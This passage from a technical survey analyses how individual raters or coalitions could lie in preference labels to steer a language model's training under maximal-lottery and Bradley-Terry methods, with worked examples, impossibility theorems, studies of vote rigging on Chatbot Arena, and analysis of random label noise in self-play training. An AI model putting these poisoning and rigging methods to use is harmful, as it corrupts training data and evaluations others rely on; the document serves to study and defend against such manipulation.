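When honest rankings already produce a majority cycle, a single lie can raise a rater's expected utility under every utility function that fits the rater's ranking. Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong give an example with five voters. Two rank a, b, c; two rank b, c, a; and one ranks c, a, b. Response a beats b by 3 to 2, b beats c by 4 to 1, and c beats a by 3 to 2. By the cycle formula, the maximal lottery assigns probability 3/5 to a and 1/5 each to b and c.

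Voter 4, who ranks b, c, a, can report c, a, b instead. Now a beats b by 4 to 1 and b beats c by only 3 to 2, while c still beats a by 3 to 2. The lottery gives c 3/5 and a and b 1/5 each. Voter 4's favourite, b, is as likely as before, but 2/5 of the probability has moved from a, their last choice, to c, their second. If this voter values b at 1, c at 0.5 and a at 0, their expected utility rises from 0.3 to 0.5.

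The voter achieves this by voting against their favourite, b, in both of its comparisons. Under the cycle formula, lowering b's margin over c reduces a's probability, and raising a's margin over b increases c's. The margin between a and c does not change, because the voter reports that comparison honestly.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend maximal lotteries for alignment because they respect majorities, treat cycles in a principled way and give some protection against irrelevant alternatives. None of these properties prevents a rater from gaining by lying. The protection against irrelevant alternatives means that removing a response that has zero probability leaves the lottery unchanged, as Hoang explains for his own rule. In the five-voter example, b has positive probability, and false labels about it reverse the ratio of a to c from 3:1 to 1:3. So once there is a cycle, a rater can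 shift the odds between two responses by lying about a third, in the game as well as in score fitting.

Under Bradley-Terry fitting, voter 4 has nothing to gain by lying, because their favourite, b, already wins with honest labels. The honest Borda scores are 1.0 for a, 1.2 for b and 0.8 for c. But voter 5, who ranks c, a, b, has a reason to lie. If they report a over c, a's score rises to 1.2 and ties with b's. At β = 0.1 with an even reference policy, this one false label raises a from 6% of answers to 50% and lowers b, voter 5's last choice, from 93% to 50%. Both methods can therefore reward a false label in this data set, but they reward different voters.

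The game's penalty can also turn a sure gain from lying into a probable loss. At τ = 0.1 with an even reference policy, the honest labels give a 44% of the time, b 39% and c 17%. Voter 4's lie changes this to 39%, 17% and 44%. Their last choice, a, becomes slightly less common, but their favourite, b, loses more than half its share. The lie now benefits them only if c is worth at least 80% as much to them as b, on a scale where a is worth nothing. This one example does not show that a penalty usually has this effect.

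### Whether a different rule could avoid the problem

Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong prove that other rules share this problem with maximal lotteries. Their first theorem covers cases with at least four responses and an odd number of voters, five or more. In these cases, every rule that always chooses the Condorcet winner when there is one lets some voter gain by lying, as judged by PC.

The proof uses eight profiles of five voters. Six have a Condorcet winner, which the rule must choose. If no voter can gain by lying to move between these six profiles and the other two, the rule must give probability 1/3 each to a, b and d in one of the two, and 1/3 each to a, b and c in the other. These two profiles differ only in one voter's ranking. That voter prefers d to c, and so can gain by lying to get the lottery that contains d.

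Their second theorem replaces the Condorcet requirement with efficiency. A rule is PC-efficient if it never chooses a lottery when another would be better by PC for some voter and at least as good for all the others. With at least four responses and any number of voters from three up, except four or six, every PC-efficient rule that treats all voters alike and all responses alike can be manipulated by PC. Random dictatorship is not PC-efficient, so the theorem does not apply to it. For example, if three of five voters rank a, b, c, one ranks b, a, c and one ranks c, a, b, random dictatorship chooses a with probability 3/5. By PC, always choosing a would be better for the first three voters and no worse for the other two.

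Consider any training method that uses only the preference matrix, chooses a response whenever every voter ranks it first, and gives the same lottery when every voter is duplicated. With four or more responses, some voter can gain by lying in some cases, as judged by PC. Unpenalised Bradley-Terry fitting meets the last two conditions when all pairs have equally many comparisons, and the unpenalised game meets them when its equilibrium is unique.

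With three responses, a better rule chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise gives each response a third of the probability, with special provisions for ties. Potthoff proposed the version without ties in 1970. Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong prove that with their provisions for ties, no voter can gain by lying, as judged by PC. When the number of voters is odd, Hoang's rule gives the same result, whereas the preference game fails in the five-voter example, where voter 4 exploited the size of the margins.

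A developer could copy Hoang's rule by rounding each estimated win rate to 1 or 0 according to the majority before solving the game. But an overwhelming majority would then count no more than a narrow one. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker describe 100 voters, of whom 49 rank c, a, b, 48 rank a, b, c, and three rank b, c, a. Although 97 voters prefer a to b, the rule with rounding (C1) picks b a third of the time, compared with only 4% for the rule without it (C2).

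They also prove that C2 schemes are the only maximal lotteries that are always efficient. For example, with nine responses and five voters, the C1 rule can give each response probability 1/9 even though another lottery gives every voter higher expected utility under any utility function that fits their ranking. But they found no such failure in their simulations, and real data may rarely contain one.

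### How often a single rater can gain

The same sensitivity to margins makes C2 schemes among the most manipulable maximal lotteries. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker prove that some voter can always gain by lying under a C2 scheme if every response loses to at least one other and every possible ranking appears at least once. The result also holds for any other scheme in which a larger margin always counts for more.

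Brandl, Brandt and Stricker then measured how often such lies exist. For each combination of three to six responses and up to 29 voters, they drew 2,000 random data sets, with every distribution of rankings equally likely. For each type of voter, they tried every false ranking and checked whether the new lottery dominated the honest one. As the number of voters grew, the share of data sets that a C2 voter could manipulate quickly approached the share without a Condorcet winner, which is about a quarter for five responses. The share that a C1 voter could manipulate with five responses was much lower and fell as voters were added, because one voter can rarely reverse a majority. They expect lower figures for real preferences, because these have a Condorcet winner more often than the random data sets do.

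These frequencies count any gain, however small. If each group in the five-voter example were 100 times larger, and one of the 200 people who rank b, c, a told the same lie as voter 4, the lottery over a, b and c would change from 60%, 20% and 20% to 59.6%, 20% and 20.4%. That person would still gain for certain, but only 0.4 percentage points of probability would move from a to c. Under unpenalised Bradley-Terry fitting, no single person in this data set can change the result, because b leads a by 0.2 in Borda score and each false label closes only 0.002 of that gap. It would take more than 100 liars to replace b with a, and then the whole policy would switch. A count of manipulable data sets therefore makes the game look worse than score fitting here, although each lie has little effect on the lottery.

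The theorems also assume that each voter supplies one full set of comparisons. In language model training, a rater who supplies a fifth of the labels has as much influence as a fifth of the electorate, so results about blocs and coalitions matter more than results about one voter among many.

### Coalitions under Borda and Condorcet rules

*Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) compares how easily coalitions can manipulate the standard ranking-based voting rules. A rule is manipulable in an election if some set of voters could lie and get a winner that all of them prefer. In Durand's model, each voter has a fixed reference ranking with probability θ and otherwise a completely random one. Every rule he studies has a threshold value of θ. In a large electorate, a coalition can almost always succeed below that threshold and almost never above it.

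Borda's threshold is (m − 2)/(m + 1) for m candidates, which rises with m because more candidates let a liar exaggerate more. A share (1 − θ)/2 of voters prefer the second candidate in the reference ranking to the first. If they all rank the second candidate top and the first bottom, each gives the second a lead of m − 1 points. An equal share of random voters prefer the first candidate and rank honestly, which gives the first an average lead of only (m + 1)/3 points per voter. The remaining share θ, who hold the reference ranking, each give the first a lead of 1 point. The first candidate stays ahead if the honest leads outweigh the false ones, which requires θ to exceed the threshold.

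Durand shows that the threshold is at most 1/4 for rules that always choose the Condorcet winner. When θ is above 1/4, the reference ranking's top candidate is almost certain to be what he calls a resistant Condorcet winner, meaning that for any two rivals, more than half the voters prefer that candidate to both. The share θ of voters who hold the reference ranking all do, and each random voter does with probability 1/3. In a large electorate the total share is therefore θ + (1 − θ)/3, which exceeds 1/2 when θ exceeds 1/4.

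| Candidates | Borda threshold | Highest possible threshold for a Condorcet rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.25 |

Durand considers only rules that choose a single winner, not maximal lotteries, but part of the argument also applies to the unpenalised preference game. Suppose all the members of a coalition prefer the same response d to a resistant Condorcet winner. For any other response e, a majority of raters prefer the winner to both d and e. These raters are outside the coalition and label honestly, so the winner still beats both d and e. Since this holds for every e, the game gives the same answer as before. The argument does not cover coalitions whose members prefer different responses to the winner, like the two liars in Hoang's seven-rater example.

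Data from real preferences support the ordering. Durand tested the rules on 11,215 profiles based on Netflix film ratings and 10,044 based on political elections, with three to 11 candidates each. Overall manipulability differed greatly between the two data sets, but the ranking of the rules was much the same and mostly matched the thresholds. With three candidates in the Netflix data, Borda's rule was about as vulnerable as the weakest group of Condorcet rules, and it became more vulnerable than that group as the number of candidates grew.

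Finding a successful lie under Borda's rule is also fairly easy in practice. *An Empirical Study of Borda Manipulation* (2010) tested two greedy procedures for planning a coalition's votes, based on methods for packing bins and scheduling jobs on several processors. It concluded that the rule offers little defence against manipulation by coalitions.

Durand counts an election as manipulable even if the coalition needs nearly half the voters, so the manipulation rates do not measure how much influence each false label has. They do show that organised liars have more opportunities under Borda's rule than under Condorcet rules when there are many options. The film experiment by Kim and colleagues also suggests this and, unlike Durand's work, includes a maximal lottery.

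## Whether the theorems' conditions hold for language-model raters

Most of the favourable results about lying under maximal lotteries require that the honest labels have a Condorcet winner and that every voter ranks the same alternatives. Preference data for language models may meet neither condition. Raters who know little about each other's labels may also be unable to find a lie that benefits them.

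### How often a Condorcet winner exists

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) studies m labelers who each rank all n responses to a prompt. The labelers follow the Luce model, in which every response has a positive weight. A labeler picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second from the remaining responses in the same way, and continues until the ranking is complete. If the weights are equal, every ranking is equally likely.

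Liu and colleagues fix the number of labelers at three or more, keep the weights between two positive limits and let the number of responses grow. The chance that the majorities contain a cycle then approaches 1 exponentially fast. The chance of a Condorcet winner falls towards zero more slowly, roughly in proportion to

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. That is n^(−1/2) for three labelers, n^(−2/3) for five and n^(−1) for any even number. With three labelers and equal weights, a Condorcet winner exists about 9% of the time for 1,000 responses and 3% for 10,000. The chance still tends to zero if a minority of labelers, slightly under half at most, submit arbitrary rankings without knowing the others' choices.

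These results describe small panels. In the Luce model, a labeler prefers y to z with probability λ_y/(λ_y + λ_z), where λ is each response's weight. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with log λ as the score, so in the whole population the response with the largest weight beats every other, and there are no cycles. Suppose the best response has twice the weight of each of 1,000 rivals, so that two-thirds of people prefer it to any one of them. It is the Condorcet winner less than 0.1% of the time among three labelers, but more than 99% of the time among 210. Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences, but under their assumptions this is true only of a small panel's majorities, not the population's.

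Real populations may also have cycles that remain however many raters are added, because groups can differ in ways the Luce model leaves out. Liu and colleagues estimate by simulation that, for three responses, about 6% of all possible mixtures of the six rankings produce a cycle.

With more than three responses, there can be a Condorcet winner even when some of the responses form a cycle. In one of their examples, three responses beat each other in a circle, with 51%, 51% and 54% of the votes, but a fourth beats all three, with 53%, 52% and 51%. The unpenalised game always gives the fourth. They prove that without ties the responses divide into levels. Each level is either a single response or a cycle, and every response beats everything in the levels below. The equilibrium uses only the top level, so a cycle further down has no effect on the policy.

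Cycle counts are therefore a poor guide to how often the theorems apply. A set of 100 responses contains 161,700 triples. At the 1.4% rate that Ahmed and colleagues measured for PairRM, more than 2,200 of them would be cycles, yet one response could still beat all the others.

Election data show how often a Condorcet winner exists. *BallotRank* (2026) reports a Condorcet winner in 73.62% of 22,309 polls from an online voting service and in 98.69% of 1,070 Scottish council elections. The online polls that had a winner averaged nine choices and 33 ballots. Small electorates may explain much of the difference, partly because ties are more likely with few ballots and can leave a poll without a winner. A prompt with a handful of raters is more like the online polls than the council elections.

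Most of the evidence on language models concerns models that act as judges. Cycles in their judgements can enter the preference matrix if the preference model starts from a language model's comparisons and is then refined on human data, as Munos and colleagues suggest. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found non-transitive judgements from GPT-4-Turbo in all four of its test scenarios, and generally more of them when the compared models were close in performance. GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse in every scenario. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reviews other studies and likewise finds that intransitivity is common, varies between models and tasks, and is worse for weaker judges. According to *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), a model's choices may mix several consistent orderings, which can produce cycles as a divided electorate does.

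If preference cycles are most common among responses of similar quality, a capable model will tend to have cycles among its best responses, where they affect the equilibrium. The preference margins between these responses are small, so the majority can lose only a little, but a few false labels can still change the unpenalised policy a lot.

Whether a Condorcet winner exists can also depend on whom the developer asks. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) describes comparisons of language models in which the English group has a Condorcet winner and the Spanish group has a three-way cycle. Changing the mix of the two groups can noticeably change the maximal lottery even when no majority reverses. Nobody seems to have measured how often human raters have no Condorcet winner among the responses to a prompt.

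### What counts as a vote

Munos and colleagues define P(y≻z) as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to z, and they train the preference model on individual labels. Each label is then a vote on a single pair, and the model never receives the voter's other preferences. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per rater cannot distinguish people who are all indifferent between two responses from people who split evenly into strong supporters and strong opponents. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the different types of rater.

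Sparse labels can also hide a Condorcet winner. Suppose 60% of people prefer a to each of nine other responses. If each pair has one label from a randomly chosen rater, a wins all nine comparisons 1% of the time (0.6⁹). With 101 labels per pair, a wins a majority of the labels in all nine comparisons about 83% of the time.

Many data sets have far fewer than 101 labels per pair. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a data set about how AI agents handle private information, contains 3,516 human annotations of 1,350 response pairs, or about 2.6 per pair. Two annotators agreed 78.1% of the time, and Cohen's κ, which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.606. If a pair has three labels split 2–1, one rater on the majority side can reverse the result by lying. The lie would be hard to spot because honest annotators also disagree in more than a fifth of cases.

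Raters who label pairs one at a time can give answers that don't fit any ranking. Three responses have six possible rankings, but their three pairs have eight possible sets of answers. Six of these sets each match a ranking, and the other two are cycles, such as a over b, b over c and c over a. With five responses, there are 120 rankings and 1,024 sets of answers. A developer can't assume that a rater who gives a cyclic set is lying, because Munos and colleagues note that researchers have long debated whether individuals have non-transitive preferences.

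Being able to label each pair separately, rather than submit a ranking, can help a liar under score fitting. Suppose ten raters have each ranked five responses. The liar's target has 19 wins, three rivals have 20 each, and the fourth rival has 21. The liar is the eleventh rater and votes for the target in all four of its comparisons, which brings it to 23. If the liar has to submit a ranking, some rival gets three more wins and finishes with at least 23, so the target can at best tie. With separate labels, the liar can give two of the rivals on 20 two more wins each, and the other two rivals one each. No rival then has more than 22, so the target has the highest Borda score.

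When the honest labels have a Condorcet winner, the preference game's guarantee holds even if a lying rater's answers are cyclic and so fit no ranking, because the proof depends only on how that rater labels pairs that include the winner. A rater with a small enough share of the labels on each assigned pair still cannot gain by lying, as judged by PC.

The guarantee can fail if raters choose which comparisons to report. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, who each chose one of four responses to each of 20 prompts. Each choice implies a preference for the chosen response over the other three, but leaves the three pairs among those others unlabeled.

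Suppose 40 raters rank three responses in the order a, c, b; 35 rank them b, c, a; and 25 rank c first. With full rankings, c is the Condorcet winner, beating a by 60 to 40 and b by 65 to 35. If each rater reports only a first choice, a gets 40 votes, b gets 35 and c gets 25, so a wins under both training methods. If the 35 raters who prefer b falsely choose c instead, c beats a by 60 to 40, and those raters get their second choice rather than their last.

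This lie succeeds even though a is the Condorcet winner under honest first choices. The theorems rule it out by assuming that the liars' honest votes already support every response they prefer to the winner. Here, a rater who honestly chooses b records no preference for c over a, but can add one by falsely choosing c. A developer who asks only for first choices therefore loses part of the protection that assigned pairs or full rankings would give.

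Zhang and colleagues also released Community Alignment, a preference data set with 233,319 comparisons. For more than 2,582 of its prompt-response sets, a developer can estimate the majority preference from the labels of at least ten annotators.

Some projects do collect rankings. In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), about 1,000 participants from 19 countries each ranked four responses to each of up to 20 prompts. After cleaning, 986 prompts remained, which allows at most about 20 rankings per prompt. These rankings are close to the ballots in the theorems, but they cover only four responses per prompt, and a trained model can give many others.

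### What raters know

Raters know their own preferences, their instructions and the responses they compare. They usually cannot see other raters' labels, and they may not know whether the developer fits scores or trains a preference game, let alone the size of the penalty. In the study by Hitzig and colleagues, participants could write their own criteria for a good response, but nobody else saw those criteria.

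In the game, a lie that helps a voter in one situation can hurt them in another. Voter 4 in the five-voter cycle described earlier values b, c and a at 1, 0.5 and 0. If this voter falsely prefers c to b and labels the other pairs honestly, all three margins become equal and the maximal lottery gives each response a third of the time. The voter gains as much as from the earlier lie, with only one false label.

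Now suppose that b beats a, b beats c by only 3 to 2, and c beats a. The same false label makes c the Condorcet winner instead of b, so the voter's utility falls from 1 to 0.5. If these are the only two possibilities, the lie is worthwhile only if the voter thinks the cycle is more than 2.5 times as likely as this case.

Score fitting can be easier to manipulate without knowing the exact margins. A rater can pull down a rival response by falsely preferring an unpopular third response to it, and needs to know only that the third response has little chance of winning.

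Some raters know more than others. Members of an organised group can compare the tasks they receive and use opinion polls to guess how others will label political prompts. Anyone can also study earlier raters' choices in public data sets such as Community Alignment before labelling similar prompts.

### Evidence of strategic lying

There is no known case of raters lying to steer a language model through its training labels. Carelessness is easier to document. *ProactBench* (2026) describes a study in which eight workers gave 146 ratings of response pairs. Excluding ties, workers preferred one of the two kinds of response about 80% of the time. One worker preferred it in only 20% of 20 comparisons and spent a median of 20 seconds on each, although the paper estimates that careful reading takes at least 60 seconds.

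This worker's speed suggests carelessness, but careless answers are not always random. Someone who flipped a coin for each of 20 comparisons would have less than a 1% chance of choosing the popular kind of response four times or fewer. A habit or an unusual preference could explain the pattern. Without the timings, the labels would look much like those of someone trying to promote the other kind of response.

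The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that raters are honest, because developers rarely publish what they know about individual raters and a careful liar would look like someone with a minority opinion. Most paid raters have little reason to lie, since each supplies a small share of the labels and may never use the resulting model. The motive is stronger for a company, a political group or anyone else with a lasting interest in what the model says.

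### Votes on public leaderboards

Model developers gain publicity from ranking higher on public leaderboards. The evidence of manipulation there also comes mainly from simulations. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) used an offline copy of Chatbot Arena (later LMArena) and found that an attacker could change the rankings with roughly a thousand votes. The researchers worked with the site's developers on defences, including login and tests to block bots. They estimate that these defences make such attacks substantially more expensive.

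*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) simulated attacks on about 1.7 million past votes covering 129 models. Some strategies raised a model's rank with only hundreds of new votes, well under 0.1% of the total. The most efficient strategies also used comparisons that did not include the target model, as in the later experiment by Fleisig and colleagues. The defences it tested did not fully prevent the manipulation. These studies show that manipulation is feasible, but not that anyone has done it on the live site.

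Leaderboard votes and training labels both compare two answers, and both are often used to fit a Bradley-Terry model, in which a comparison between two items can change a third item's score. But a leaderboard ranks a fixed list of models that each receive many votes, whereas training data may contain thousands of prompts with a few labels each. A leaderboard also publishes its rankings, so an attacker can see whether their votes are working and adjust how they vote. A paid rater normally gets no such feedback and cannot choose which pairs to label.

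The two cases are more alike when a developer collects comparisons from users of a public chatbot. Those users can write their own prompts and may be able to open several accounts. They can also test later versions of the model to see what changed, though they would have difficulty telling whether their own labels caused the change.

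## Random label errors and the robustness claim for self-play

The other usual reason for preferring the game is robustness to noise. Swamy and colleagues say they prove, and confirm in experiments, that their algorithm, self-play preference optimisation (SPO), is more robust to noisy preferences than earlier methods. But the proof is about how quickly SPO approaches the equilibrium, and two versions of the paper report conflicting results on noise.

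### How self-play finds the equilibrium

SPO trains a single policy by comparing its own responses with each other. Each round has four steps:

1. The policy gives several responses to the same prompt.
2. Raters, or a model that stands in for them, compare each response with the others.
3. Each response receives its average result as a reward, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. This estimates the response's margin over the current policy.
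4. A learning algorithm makes the better-rewarded responses more likely, and the next round starts from the new policy.

The guarantee requires a no-regret algorithm in step 4. Regret after T rounds, written Reg(T), is the algorithm's total loss minus the loss that the best single policy would have had against the same opponents. An algorithm is no-regret if Reg(T)/T tends to zero whatever the opponents do. One such algorithm, Hedge, multiplies each response's probability by exp(η × reward), where η is the learning rate, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

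Swamy and colleagues prove that the average of the policies from T rounds is a 2·Reg(T)/T-approximate minimax winner. Any policy has a margin of zero against itself, so SPO's total loss is zero. Its regret is therefore the total margin by which the best fixed policy would have beaten the policies from all the rounds. Dividing by T shows that no policy can beat the average policy by more than Reg(T)/T. The theorem's figure is twice as large because it is the sum of two identical players' shortfalls.

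Developers normally look for an equilibrium by training two policies against each other, which is often unstable and requires storing two models. SPO avoids both problems because the game is symmetric. If two players start with the same policy and use the same algorithm, they receive the same rewards and make the same updates, so they stay identical.

With a well-chosen learning rate, Hedge keeps Reg(T)/T below √(2·ln n/T) for n responses. For 1,000 responses, about 138,000 rounds are enough to ensure that no policy beats the average by more than 0.01. Swamy and colleagues prove a faster rate, roughly 1/T instead of 1/√T, when one response beats all the others by a clear gap.

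The theorem covers the average policy, but developers usually keep a single policy from training. SPO's practical version keeps the one that does best on validation data. If the majorities form a cycle, a policy trained with Hedge can keep moving around the cycle even as the average settles. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that the last policy converges in a simple self-play method equivalent to online IPO. It also identifies a possible source of instability and addresses it by adding an outer procedure to the self-play updates.

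### Adversarial opponents and adversarial labels

A no-regret guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the losses in every round. It doesn't protect against adversarial labels, because it compares the algorithm with the best fixed policy on the losses the algorithm received. In SPO these losses come from the reported labels, so the average policy approaches the equilibrium of the reported preferences, including the false ones.

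In the narrow-majority data set, for example, SPO's average policy approaches always answering b after three labels are flipped. Its regret per round tends to zero, even though b truly loses to a by a margin of 0.04. The majority-loss bound caps the true margin of defeat at δ, plus Reg(T)/T if training has not fully converged.

### Errors that are equally likely on every label

Suppose careless raters flip each label with probability ε, independently of the other labels and of the responses they are comparing. A response that truly wins a share P of its comparisons then appears to win

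(1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) = ε + (1 − 2ε)P,

so its margin becomes (1 − 2ε) times the true margin. Every payoff in the preference game shrinks by the same factor. As long as ε is below ½, the best policy against any opponent is still the best, and the unpenalised equilibrium does not change. This is also true of cycles, because the factor cancels in the cycle formula.

Score fitting is also protected from these errors if every pair of responses is compared equally often. With m responses, the errors change a Borda score B to (m − 1)ε + (1 − 2ε)B, which leaves the order of the responses unchanged. With unlimited labels and no penalty, both methods therefore give the same result as they would without errors.

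When some pairs have no comparisons, random errors can change the Bradley-Terry order. Suppose raters compare only three pairs among four responses. Response a beats c 99% of the time, d beats c 90% of the time, and b beats d 90% of the time. Adding up the log-odds puts a ahead of b by 4.60 − 2.20 − 2.20 = 0.20. A 10% error rate turns 99% into 89.2% and 90% into 82%, which puts b ahead by 0.92. The errors shrink the log-odds of the 99% win more than the combined log-odds of the two 90% wins. A preference game would need estimates for the missing pairs before it could choose a response.

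Random label errors do change the equilibrium of the penalised game. Substituting the noisy win rates into the equilibrium formula is equivalent to replacing τ with τ/(1 − 2ε). In the colour example at τ = 0.1, an error rate of 20% lowers blue from 64% of answers to 53%, and raises red from 31% to 38% and green from 5% to 9%. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* identifies the penalised equilibrium with what economists call a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better options more often but not always. Random label errors make players favour the better options less strongly. A developer who knows ε can undo the effect by multiplying τ by (1 − 2ε).

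No single change of β would do the same for score fitting, because random errors shrink large log-odds by a greater proportion than small ones. With ε = 0.2, the log-odds of a 60–40 pair fall by about 40%, from 0.41 to 0.24, but those of a 99–1 pair fall by about 71%, from 4.60 to 1.35. In the game, both preferences weaken by 40%. The developer can instead correct the win rates before fitting, by subtracting ε from each and dividing the result by 1 − 2ε, but this also requires a good estimate of ε.

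### The cost in labels

Errors also make it harder to tell a real majority from a chance result. The difference between the two sides' votes grows in proportion to the number of labels, while chance variation grows with the square root of that number. Errors multiply the margin by 1 − 2ε, so the developer needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels to be equally sure of the result.

| Error rate ε | Margins multiplied by | τ = 0.1 acts like | Labels needed |
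|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 1.6 times as many |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.17 | 2.8 times as many |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 6.3 times as many |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 25 times as many |

For example, identifying the majority correctly 97.5% of the time takes about 92 labels for a 60–40 pair without errors, and about 263 if ε is 0.2. For near-unanimous pairs, errors increase the number of labels needed by a larger factor than the table shows, because those labels have little chance variation without errors. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025), which gives guarantees for a family of preference-training objectives, also finds that the number of samples needed rises sharply when noise is high or when preferred and rejected answers are hard to separate.

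Both training methods have this drawback, but with a limited number of labels one may be wrong more often than the other. The next table uses the two earlier data sets, in which a is the right choice under both methods. Each of the 100 labels per pair is treated as an independent draw, and the table shows how often b leads a by chance. In the game, b leads if it wins a majority of the a–b labels, and under score fitting it leads if it has the higher Borda score.

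| Data set | Game, no errors | Game, ε = 0.2 | Score fitting, no errors | Score fitting, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a beats b 60–40, both beat c 90–10 | 2% | 10% | 3% | 14% |
| a beats b 52–48, a beats c 90–10, b beats c 60–40 | 31% | 37% | 0.1% | 4% |

The game does slightly better on the first data set and far worse on the second. As with deliberate flips, score fitting benefits when the better response also does better against other responses. In the narrow-majority data set, most of the game's mistakes occur even without label errors, because 100 labels are too few to establish a 52–48 majority. As before, these mistakes do the majority little harm.

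Swamy and colleagues make the opposite argument using a population split evenly between two options. A reward model may score one option slightly higher by chance, and strongly optimising that score produces a policy that almost always chooses it, which leaves half the population unsatisfied. But the unpenalised game has the same problem, because a chance majority of 51 labels to 49 is enough to make its policy choose one option every time. The policy stays evenly mixed only if the labels tie exactly, a penalty keeps it near an even mix, or training stops early.

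### Errors that depend on the responses

Raters make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues replace the constant ε with a flip probability ε_yz that depends on the pair. Label flips then multiply the margin of y over z by (1 − 2ε_yz).

In this case the game has a real advantage. If every error rate is below ½, no majority reverses, and with enough labels the unpenalised game still gives the Condorcet winner every time. Borda scores don't have this protection. In the first data set of the table above, suppose only the comparison between a and c is difficult, and honest raters mislabel it at random 30% of the time. Response a then appears to beat c by only 66 to 34, and its Borda score falls from 1.50 to 1.26. Score fitting now chooses response b, which is still at 1.30.

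The protection is weaker when there is no Condorcet winner. In a cycle where a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by a margin of 0.2, the equilibrium gives each option a third. If 25% of the labels on the b–c pair are wrong, that pair's margin halves and the equilibrium moves to 20% for a and 40% each for b and c. Score fitting still changes more, from a three-way tie to always choosing c. The version of maximal lotteries that uses only the sign of each margin doesn't change.

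Errors can also favour one response in a pair. Let e_y be the chance that a rater who prefers y marks z by mistake, and e_z the chance of the opposite error. The reported margin is

(1 − e_y − e_z) × (true margin) + e_z − e_y,

and the last two terms can reverse a majority. If 60 of 100 raters prefer the shorter of two answers but a fifth of those 60 mark the longer one by mistake, the shorter answer gets only 48 votes. With just these two answers, both methods then prefer the longer one, and collecting more labels won't help.

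*On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* argues that training can treat asymmetric noise as symmetric. This could work for a bias towards whichever answer appears first. If each answer appears first half the time, e_y and e_z swap places between the two orders and the extra terms cancel. Changing the order does not remove a bias towards longer answers, because an answer's length does not depend on its position.

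### The noise experiments

Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on simulated movement tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. The simulator scores each attempt, so the correct label for a pair is the attempt with the higher score. They then flipped labels at random. On a task in which a walker has to stand, for example, the flip rates ranged from 0.1 to 0.4.

The baseline was a Bradley-Terry reward model that was continually updated with new comparisons during training. Both methods used the same learning algorithm and policy network sizes, and each ran with 10 random seeds. SPO compared every new attempt with a queue of 100 recent attempts, instead of the usual 10, because the labels were noisier.

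An earlier version of the paper reports that SPO was more robust than the reward model. On average, SPO's performance fell to the reward model's level only when the flip probability was 0.1 higher for SPO, and SPO still learned consistently at a flip probability of 0.3. The version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024 reports that SPO matched the reward model on some tasks and did noticeably worse on others. The published results don't support the general claim of robustness in the paper's abstract and introduction.

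The researchers attribute the weaker results to a difference in averaging. A reward model learns from comparisons across many attempts, so independent errors partly cancel. SPO instead calculates each attempt's reward from that attempt's own comparisons. At a flip rate of 0.3, a true margin of 0.2 shrinks to 0.08, while the average of 100 labels varies by about 0.1 by chance. The learning algorithm smooths out some of this noise, but it starts from a noisier reward.

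The reward model may also have had more labels to learn from than SPO. In the corresponding noise-free experiment, it used 2.5 million comparisons and SPO used 1 million, and the researchers did not try to reduce either number. Having 2.5 times as many labels could offset most of the effect of a 20% error rate.

The tests could not show whether an equilibrium withstands label noise better than a score does. A single true reward determined every correct label, so both methods had the same best policy, and independent label flips did not change it. The experiments compared two ways of estimating a reward from noisy labels and did not include language models.

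In the earlier version, Swamy and colleagues also argue that a flip rate of 0.3 is realistic. If two raters independently make errors with probability ε, they disagree with probability 2ε(1 − ε), which is 42% at ε = 0.3 and, they say, matches the disagreement seen in practice. But this calculation assumes that every disagreement comes from an error. In the privacy data set described earlier, two annotators agreed 78.1% of the time, which would imply an error rate of about 12.5% if annotators shared true preferences. If their true preferences sometimes differed, the error rate was lower and some of the apparent noise was real disagreement.

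### Corrupted feedback during training

Research on dueling bandits does study deliberate corruption. In a dueling bandit problem, an algorithm picks two options each round and receives only a label marking the winner. Its regret measures how much worse its choices were than the best option.

The corruption model comes from ordinary bandits, where the feedback is a numerical reward. In *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018), an adversary alters some of the rewards, as in click fraud or fake reviews. C is the largest change to a reward in each round, summed over all rounds. The paper gives an algorithm whose regret grows in proportion to C, even when C is not known in advance. It also proves that any algorithm with optimal performance on clean data must have regret that grows at least in proportion to C.

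Agarwal et al. extended the model to dueling bandits in 2021. Their regret bound is the bound for clean data plus a term proportional to C. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) improves on their result when there is a Condorcet winner. Its algorithm's regret per round tends to zero as long as C grows more slowly than the number of rounds. A thousand false labels in a million rounds therefore add little to the regret per round, whereas an adversary who keeps corrupting 1% of all labels can prevent it from tending to zero.

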